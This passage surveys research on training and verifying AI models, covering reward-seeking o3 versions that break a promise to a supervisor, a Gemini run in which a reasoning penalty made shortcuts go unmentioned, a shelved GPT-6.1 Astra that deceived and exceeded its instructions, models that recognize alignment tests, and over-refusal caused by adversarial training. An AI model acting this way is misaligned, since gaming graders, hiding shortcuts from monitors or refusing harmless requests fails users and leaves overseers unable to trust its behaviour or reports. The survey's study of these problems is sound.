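Consistency training can also change behaviour that it doesn't target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied this in models that already had a known bad trait. Some methods generate several candidate answers, score them for consistency and train the model on the best. This makes the trait more common if more consistent answers are more likely to be misaligned, and rarer if they are less likely to be.

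In most cases η varied by less than 10 percentage points, so selection should have made little difference, but the models' behaviour still changed. Even with k set to 1, which means no selection, misaligned behaviour fell by 22% in one case and 17% in another. In a third case it increased when k was 2 or 4. The paper attributes the changes mainly to the process that produces the training answers, which shifts the kind of text the model learns from. A developer who measured only consistency could miss either a rise or a fall in misaligned behaviour.

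Zhou and colleagues found that their small model handled harder questions better after training on easier ones than after training on harder ones. The harder questions used vague expressions such as "early 1980s". In one comparison, the model gave exact answers to 26.7% of the harder test questions after reinforcement learning on harder questions, and to 29.8% after training on easier ones. The gap was much larger on the easier test questions, at 27.9% against 42.7%.

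The likely reason is that the model seldom succeeded on the harder questions. The algorithm compares four attempts at each question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a question when all four fail completely. A more capable model would succeed more often and might well benefit from the harder set, so the result supports matching difficulty to ability rather than avoiding hard examples in general.

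### Hostile prompts and written principles

In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, train it to respond well to them, and search again. If A is the set of possible attacks and L(θ, x) measures how badly a model with parameters θ responds to prompt x, the ideal is to choose θ so as to minimize

max L(θ, x), taken over all x in A

A model would have a worst-case guarantee if its worst score over A were acceptable. But the search can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so in practice developers minimize the worst score they have found. The model may become very resistant to the kinds of attack included in the search while remaining vulnerable to a kind that nobody tried. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard questions after corrective training but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples.

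Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the training makes the model refuse 1% of harmless requests. The model will then refuse about 100 harmless requests for every attack it receives. Any test of a training method's benefits therefore has to count these refusals against the method.

Some developers train models on written principles and the reasons for them, instead of listing forbidden requests. If a nurse asks about a possible overdose, a model can't work out how to respond from a rule against naming a medicine's lethal dose, but it may be able to from the reason for the rule. Developers hope a model that has learned the reason will handle cases the rule's writers never considered.

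Developers can train a model to act on principles by rewarding it for doing so in realistic situations. In an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh and colleagues did this for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. OpenAI did not disclose the details of the situations, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts.

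The model improved on inputs unlike those in training. It showed more of the desired traits in subject areas kept out of training, did better on other alignment tests and became more resistant to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. But the same method had much weaker effects on other open models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Their experiment is evidence that rewarding broad traits can work, but it doesn't test whether explaining the reasons behind a principle adds anything.

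### Pleasing the grader

All these methods depend on the grader, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model with either aim gives the same answers and earns the same rewards, so training can't favour one aim over the other. The two aims lead to different behaviour when the grader makes a mistake or when nobody is grading.

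*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on artificial documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

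They then gave the models a coding task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

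The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the company's leadership valued honesty therefore barely reduced how often the model broke its promise, while learning that the grader valued honesty nearly eliminated the behavior. This is a problem for training on written principles because a model may treat a principle mainly as information about what earns a reward.

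Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in tests of coding style, where the documents might describe users as preferring one kind of loop and the grader another. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

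The late version had received no safety training, so it was not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. A replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

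Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to please the grader.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a strategy's weight grows by 10% each time it earns a reward. A trick that works on only one type of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. After 100 training steps on that type of task, both have grown equally, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight. Now suppose the 100 steps are split evenly among ten types of task, each with its own trick of the same initial weight. Each trick earns rewards in only ten steps and grows by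 a factor of 2.6. The general strategy earns rewards in all 100 and grows by a factor of about 13,800, which gives it about five times the weight of any one trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. In that model, enough variety in the training can make grader-pleasing reasoning dominant, however rare it was at the start. This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is also the standard remedy for training that doesn't carry over to new inputs. The toy models leave out a lot, though. Like grader-pleasing reasoning, honestly doing the task is a general strategy, so it should also spread if the graders are accurate.

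### Hiding a problem instead of removing it

A penalty can teach a model to keep doing something but stop mentioning it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

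A monitor that looks for such mentions could have caught at most about 89 of every 100 shortcuts before the change and 64 afterwards. The fall in mentions is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's conduct improved, and the penalty made the remaining shortcuts harder to find. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

The same problem affects the other methods in a milder form. A grader can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, or whether the model abstained on a question known to be unanswerable. But when a model avoids a shortcut, the grader can't directly observe whether it did so because the shortcut was wrong or because it predicted that the shortcut would be detected.

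### Failures that reinforcement leaves in place

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that some misalignment can remain stable under continued reinforcement, even when bad behaviour earns less than good behaviour. On its account, the misalignment is a rational response to a mistaken picture of the world, and reinforcement never corrects that picture.

Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a model earns 1 point for each correct verdict on their claims. If it always agrees, it averages 0.8 points. It could do better by checking each claim and disagreeing when the check fails, because disagreeing in those cases would be right 90% of the time. But the model's estimates leave out the value of checking, so it expects disagreement to average only 0.2, the rate at which users are wrong. It keeps agreeing and averages the 0.8 it expected, so its experience never contradicts the mistake. Doubling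 every reward doesn't help, because the model still expects more from agreeing (1.6) than from disagreeing (0.4).

Højmark and colleagues' experiment supports the premise that a model's beliefs about the world can control its behaviour. The two copies of the late o3 version had the same reward history and differed only in the documents they had read, yet one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other.

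The step from there to stability is weaker. If a model happens to disagree with a user and receives more reward than usual, the reinforcement algorithm makes disagreement more likely, whatever reward the model had predicted. Language models also sample their answers, so they sometimes produce unusual behaviour. If a model disagrees in 1% of its attempts, 40,000 attempts will include about 400 disagreements to learn from. If it disagrees once in a million attempts, there is only a 4% chance that 40,000 attempts will include even one. The trap is therefore real when the better behaviour is extremely rare, but much less secure otherwise.

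This also suggests that showing the model the better behaviour before reinforcement begins could remedy the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement failed altogether on their small model unless the model had first imitated worked solutions.

A failure can also persist even when the model has no mistaken beliefs about the world. Once Zhou and colleagues' model abstained on every question, all four attempts at a question normally earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from. A model that breaks promises to please its grader may also understand the grader correctly. *Epistemic Traps* identifies one plausible reason why more reinforcement might not help, but developers can't assume that it explains every persistent failure they see.

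### A model that fell short

Training failures can also be visible before release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests. It deceived more readily than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions to get a task done (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

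A newer model is therefore not always better behaved than its predecessors, even at a leading developer. Testing caught the problem in this case, and OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it.

The tests worked because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved while OpenAI was observing it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected the evaluator to prefer that. Such a model can pass an alignment test by doing what it expects the evaluator to prefer, and would fail its users elsewhere for the same reason, so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one.

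## Proving or testing how a model behaves

A model that can distinguish an alignment test from ordinary use can pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere. A proof based on the network's parameters avoids this problem, because it covers what the network would compute on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks and narrow properties. For large language models, researchers still depend on tests, which at best show that failures are rare.

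### Carrying an interval through a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. Suppose a network has one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, 2x − 4)

b = max(0, x + 1)

y = a − b + 5

The task is to prove that y is positive for every x from 1 to 3. Nobody can test infinitely many values, but a program called a verifier can calculate bounds on y for the whole interval. As x goes from 1 to 3, 2x − 4 goes from −2 to 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, b lies between 2 and 4. Combining the smallest a with the largest b gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 4 + 5 = 1, and combining the largest a with the smallest b gives an upper bound of 2 − 2 + 5 = 5. This gives a worst-case guarantee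 that y is positive for every input in the range.

The interval from 1 to 5 is wider than the real range of y, which is 2 to 3. For y to be 1, a would have to be 0 and b would have to be 4, but the first requires an x of at most 2 and the second requires an x of 3. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such over-approximation can lead to "stupid mistakes". It never leads to a false proof, but it can leave a true statement unproved. Here, the interval method can't show that y never exceeds 4.

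Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. For x from 1 to 2, a is 0 and b is between 2 and 3, so y is between 2 and 3. For x from 2 to 3, a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 3 and 4, so y is between 1 and 4. Since y is never above 4 in either half, the proof is complete.

### Why large networks are hard to verify

In a deeper network, each layer starts with intervals that are already too wide and widens them further. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a simple example of how bad this can get. A system holds two numbers, u and v. At each step it replaces them with 0.6(u + v) and 0.6(v − u), then adds the same small disturbance, at most ε/2 in size, to both. Apart from the disturbance, each step rotates the point (u, v) and moves it about 15% closer to zero, so the true point never gets further away than about 4.7ε. The interval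 method ignores the connection between u and v. After t steps, it can only show that each of them is within

2.5 · (1.2^t − 1) · ε

of zero. That is about 93ε after 20 steps and 22,700ε after 50. These steps follow each other in time, as when a network reads a text one token at a time, but passing intervals through successive layers can have the same effect.

A verifier can use shapes other than intervals. In this example, a disk around the point keeps the bound at 4.7ε forever. Many leading verifiers use linear formulas to record how each neuron depends on the input, which takes a lot of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies the memory of a single graphics chip as the practical limit for standard implementations.

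Another approach is to limit how much a small change in the input can change the output, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that these limits also become too pessimistic as they accumulate across layers. If each of 24 layers could at most double a change, the combined limit would allow it to grow about 17 million times, even if real changes never grew.

Exact methods avoid loose bounds by considering each ReLU's zero and nonzero outputs as separate cases. In the two-neuron example, y equals 4 − x when x is at most 2 and equals x when x is larger, which gives the exact range of 2 to 3. But every neuron whose output could be either zero or nonzero doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical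 verifiers therefore try quick bounds first and split the problem into cases only where those bounds fail.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved only 56 fewer problems, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

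Many of the properties concern robustness, for example that no small change to an image's pixels changes its label. Others are closer to ordinary engineering requirements, such as that predictions for a power grid stay within safe limits or that a controller keeps a drone stable. One set of these concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million and appears in 18 problems, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger. Two of the image classifiers are transformers, the same basic design as language models, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the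 smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

Even at these sizes, a more accurate network can be harder to verify. One image classifier was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images, and a verifier proved that it stayed right under every change of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of them. A wider version was right on 85.4%, but the proofs covered only 60.3%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on all the images that timed out, the wider one would be slightly ahead, so part of its apparent weakness may come from the verifier.

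Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another highly ranked program did so 94 times. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. When an input is very close to the boundary between two answers, the model can therefore give a different answer in use from the one the proof predicts. The organizers hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that other programs can check.

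### Certificates for language models

Proofs about language models usually concern robustness too. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the standard problem, in which a verifier must prove that the model still behaves correctly on every input within a distance ε of a given input. For text, researchers usually measure this distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts its tokens into.

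Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They let every number in the embeddings change by up to 0.002 and asked whether the most likely next token could change. For 45 of 50 samples, their bounds showed that the original most likely token stayed ahead of the others in the original top 20. When they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the figure fell to 20.

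The certificate allowed changes of only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so it doesn't cover replacing even one word with another. It covers the original text and infinitely many nearby inputs that no user could type. It is also not a strict proof, because part of the calculation uses a sample-based estimate multiplied by a safety factor of two. Computing time also rises steeply with model size. Certifying which token the second layer attends to most took about 22 seconds per sample for this model and 2,700 for a version less than three times as large.

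Other certificates do cover changes to the text itself. SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If each copy independently has a probability α of producing a safe result, the probability that at least half do is

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

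for an even N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. But if α is only 0.4, it works 37% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives α by assuming that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change. It instead allows a small probability that the attack still works, based on tests of known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new kind of attack may still work more often after the changes than the tested ones did. The defence also runs the model N times for every request.

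Image classifiers have a similar defence that adds random noise to the pixels. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly to text, because tokens are separate, with no values in between. Its method randomly removes parts of the prompt instead. The guarantee still covers only a limited amount of tampering.

Certification can sometimes cover an unlimited number of inputs if they have a regular structure. Xie and Alanwar certified small text classifiers for a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even with different small changes to each copy. On one task, models trained for this purpose kept an accuracy of over 80%. However, the inputs to a chatbot aren't limited to repeated passages.

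### Proofs about small transformers

A robustness certificate covers the inputs near one given input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a minimum accuracy for a model over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The table shows the accuracy that three kinds of proof could guarantee, averaged over the 151 models.

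| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The explanation came from studying the parameters. Each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the models copy the number that gets the most attention. The second proof uses the network's structure to show that a model that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the related inputs that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but it approximates parts of the network and has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

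These assumptions are a serious obstacle for larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they couldn't explain why the errors didn't add up, so they had to assume the worst possible combination, and the accuracy they could guarantee was too low to be useful. A model with a hundred layers would have far more such errors.

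Other researchers have since developed the method further. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to judge explanations of networks, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. The approach in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) is to change the model until a proof is possible. In a model the size of GPT-2, the researchers replaced one mechanism, a "quote circuit", with a short symbolic program and verified several of its properties on 1,280 fixed prompts. The result applies to the altered model, not to GPT-2 itself.

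### What a proof would have to establish

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. "Pick the largest number" fully specifies a task, but robustness doesn't, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition is based on a European legal requirement that chatbots disclose they are not human when someone asks. Researchers trained a network with about 4,000 parameters to recognize such questions. They collected examples, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to convert every sentence into a list of numbers, 30 in the final version. For each question, they then drew the smallest box that contained all its rewordings. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer at every point in the box.

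A successful proof covers only what happens after the language model has converted the sentence, so it doesn't establish that the system recognizes every way of asking the question. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning could fall inside. Researchers can measure how often this happens, but only by testing.

"True", "harmless" and "rational" are much harder to specify. A specification of truth would need an exact interpretation of every sentence and a complete, current description of the world. Whether an answer is harmless depends on who reads it and what they do next. For example, a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, but a poisoner could use the same answer to kill someone. Rational choice has an exact rule once someone supplies the probabilities and says how good or bad each outcome is, but no formula determines how probable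 a doctor's notes make a diagnosis, or how much worse one outcome is than another.

Developers can still specify part of what they want, for example that a program never recommends more than the maximum dose on an official list. Proving this would be valuable, but it wouldn't rule out the program recommending the wrong medicine.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with safety proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

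For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the world model would describe how valves and heaters affect the pressure in a tank, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. Before the system carried out a plan, the verifier would have to prove that the plan would keep the pressure below the maximum. The verifier could do this without analysing the network that wrote the plan, so the size of the network would no longer matter.

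The main argument for this approach is that a highly capable system could do enormous harm through a failure too rare to appear in tests. Supporters also expect AI to do much of the difficult work of building models and finding proofs. Using AI to find the proofs looks much more realistic than it did in 2024, now that language models settle open conjectures with computer-checked proofs.

Critics object mainly to the other two parts of the framework. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not the physical world. He also argues that nobody can model or measure complex systems like human biology precisely enough to prove that an AI system won't cause harm. In the chemical plant example, the proof would fail if a valve stuck and the world model didn't allow for it.

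Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that engineers already handle uncertainty with safety margins, and that a world model could include stuck valves. This is a good reply for a chemical plant, where the physics is well understood and excess pressure is easy to define. It is much weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how they will react, and better automated provers don't provide one. The approach is therefore plausible for some machines and industrial systems, but not yet for a general assistant.

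### What a clean test shows

Testing needs no world model, and it can use the model exactly as it will run. Suppose that a model has no failures in n independent trials, on requests drawn at random from those it will receive. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean test would happen less than one time in 20. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

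With 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a million failures in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses would produce at most one failure on average, testers would need three billion clean trials. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Asking the same thing a hundred times

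Many safety tests try each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models 90 prompts from a range of risk categories and sampled 100 responses to each at temperature zero. Another model judged the responses. For every tested model, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 samples than after three. This is expected because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three trials and a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred.

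The measured rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The table shows the expected number of failures per 100,000 responses for two of the models.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,262 | 5,361 |
| Also other failures to refuse | 1,715 | 19,504 |
| Also gibberish | 7,821 | 19,504 |

Gemma failed 2.5 to 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. These rates are for risky prompts, so they would greatly overestimate failures in everyday use. A temperature of zero wasn't always the safest setting, since GPT-OSS's overall failure rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8.

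Repeating prompts also makes a test look larger than it is. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each model, using 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, the limit of 3/9,000, or 0.03%, would have applied only to those 90 prompts. For new prompts from the same source, n is 90, and up to 3.3% of them could fail every time. A developer who wants to know about new requests should therefore use most of the test runs on different prompts. Repetition is more useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally and for measuring consistency, as pass^k does.

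### Estimating failures too rare to see

Broadwater's trials used about 1,800 tokens each, including the judge's, so three billion trials would take 5.4 trillion tokens. Researchers can estimate very small probabilities with less computation. If the failure is a particular string of text, they can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the string's tokens. They can then measure a one-in-a-billion chance in a single run, whereas ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss it. This doesn't work directly for a failure such as "any dangerous advice", which could be worded in countless ways.

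Importance sampling deliberately tests rare kinds of request more often and then corrects for it. Take the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes, and suppose that one request in a million mentions a fishing trip. A random sample of 3,000 requests would probably include none. A tester could instead use 1,000 prompts of which 100 mention fishing. These prompts are 100,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure among them counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If nine fail, the estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is

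9 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 9 × 10^−8

or about one request in 11 million. The tester has to know that fishing matters, or have a method of finding out. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton automated the search for such inputs in small transformers. Their importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

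Jones and colleagues' forecasts extrapolate from the test prompts with the highest measured risk. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. Extending this pattern gives a forecast of about one in 1,000 for the riskiest of 100,000. The forecast would be wrong if a hidden trigger, such as a fishing trip, broke the pattern. Even with these methods, Arvan is right that a model can pass any finite set of tests and still fail elsewhere.

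### What can invalidate a good result

Even a small distribution shift invalidates the 3/n limit. If 1% of a firm's requests are of a new type that the model gets wrong 20% of the time, these alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit from 3,000 trials without a failure.

Attackers cause a more extreme shift because they search for failures. An attacker may easily find a prompt that an ordinary user would write once in a billion requests, and that prompt may then work every time for everyone who copies it. An attacker can also succeed by repeating a prompt that works in only 1% of tries. For attacks, a developer needs either a guarantee that covers the worst input or an estimate of how much effort a successful search takes.

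The judge that grades the answers may also make errors. If it detects only 80% of failures, 3,000 clean results put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind. And if it wrongly flags 1% of good answers when the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 10 of every 11 flagged answers are fine, and people have to check them all to find the real failures.

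Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. If it does, the test measures how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and a larger test of the same kind only measures this more precisely.

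Developers can investigate by changing the clues and comparing the results, as Anthropic did when it edited a transcript to make the real setting more obvious. They can also test models on recorded requests from real users, which look less like tests. Agents are harder to test realistically. To test whether an agent would delete a company's files, for example, developers need a convincing copy of the company's systems.

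## Checking each answer instead of trusting the model

Developers who can't establish in advance how a model will behave can still check each output before anyone relies on it. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a calculator can confirm the multiplication, regardless of how the model found the factors or whether it would fail on the next number.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong output. A system that releases only what a sound checker accepts will never release a wrong output, whatever the input and however unreliable its model. This guarantee doesn't require proving anything about the network itself. But the system will sometimes release nothing. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, the system has a 37% chance of having no answer after 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance after 500.

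With a sound checker, a weak model only costs more. With an unsound one, it also lets errors through. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 1% and the questions are easy enough that the model is right 90% of the time, 99.9% of the accepted answers are right. With the same checker, that figure falls to about 50% on questions so hard that the model is right only 1% of the time.

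### Proofs that a computer can check

The most reliable checkers are in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software. In Lean, the system used for most of the recent AI proofs, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules.

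The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, found by an internal AI system. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the system's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A person would need more than 700 years to read that much text, even without stopping. Lean's kernel checks only the final proof, which GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write in Lean and check.

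Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that it takes about 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours. The drop to 17 hours with OpenAI's system is enormous, though the comparison is a little unfair because it sets one person's working time against the elapsed time of a system that may have run many copies of a model at once.

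OpenAI's Lean proof, which concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup without any outside force. It came with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but without the numerical part of the argument. The same month, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, and released it as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Nobody is going to read all of those lines, but a reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

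### What a checked proof leaves to trust

The kernel can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted even though it was invalid. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.) Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Another researcher used the bug to write a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

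A second, independently written kernel should have caught the error, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main such kernel, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. A model searching for anything the kernels will accept can find a proof that exploits both bugs. So even if two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their bugs were unrelated, we couldn't assume that both would accept only one in a million.

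Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and also proved it consistent, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. A compiler bug could still make con-leche work incorrectly, so there is also a version in another programming language, Rust. Users still have to trust some software, but a false proof now gets through only if several different programs accept it.

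The formal statement is harder to protect, because no kernel can check whether it means what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to replace "equals" with a weaker condition, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but established nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

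OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raised a subtler version of this difficulty. The prize problem's official description, written in 2000, allows a solution with an outside force, but most experts were thinking of a fluid without one, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Soon after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's blowup disappears when the force is removed. The AI system had solved the problem as written, but not the version most experts cared about. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof addresses that version.

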